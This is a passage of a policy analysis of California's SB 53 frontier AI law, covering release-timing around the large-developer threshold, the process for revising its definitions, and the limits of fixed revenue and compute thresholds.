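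Moving a release date is easier and costs less. The developer in the earlier example knows by March that it will become a large developer in January. If it plans to release another model on January 10, it can move the release to December 20 and publish only the basic report. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but legislators could by requiring a newly large developer to publish risk summaries for all the frontier models it already offers.

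### Who can change the definitions

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General, starting January 1, 2027, replace its definition of a large developer by regulation and revise it every year. Without such a regulation, the original definition would have remained in force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that a new definition could use capabilities or money as well as compute.

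By September, according to the committee, legislators had replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology on how to define "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature does not have to act on them. If it acted on the first recommendations as quickly as it passed SB 53, new definitions would take effect around the start of 2028.

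The California Department of Technology has published little so far. Its page on the yearly review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invites comments on each definition and announces information sessions, but the department will consider only comments it received before June 1, 2026. It may publish the comments with the senders' names. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, in the State of California's register of agency reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the first report's due date and lists no report yet.

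The department can recommend a capability test, but the law's criteria make one harder to justify. The department must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply early, but a capability test is not simple and developers cannot apply it early. Its recommended definitions must also align with any federal definition that Congress or an agency adopts, as far as that fits the law's purposes. If only California changed its definitions, they would no longer match New York's and Illinois's. The Reason Foundation wants states to follow the same national and international standards so that developers do not face a different definition in each state.

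LawAI argued that any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that a measure such as pretraining compute may work less well within a year. California's process is slow by that standard, but it keeps an unelected official from greatly widening or narrowing the law, which matters more if the law's duties become heavier.

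### Fixed thresholds in a growing industry

SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures. If prices rose 3 percent a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. The law would then impose its heavier duties on companies smaller in real terms than those it covers now.

Industry growth matters much more than inflation. A developer that earns $50 million this year and doubles its revenue annually will earn $800 million in four years. Adjusting the threshold for 3 percent annual inflation would raise it from $500 million to only about $563 million, so the developer would cross it in the same year either way. Indexing would keep the threshold's real value steady but would do little to limit the number of large developers.

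The fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as training runs grow. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notes that the yearly review is meant to keep the law focused on the most advanced models, but that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace. Better training methods also allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold. Raising the threshold would therefore cover fewer companies but miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would do the reverse. To solve both problems, legislators would have to use another measure alongside compute or in place of it.
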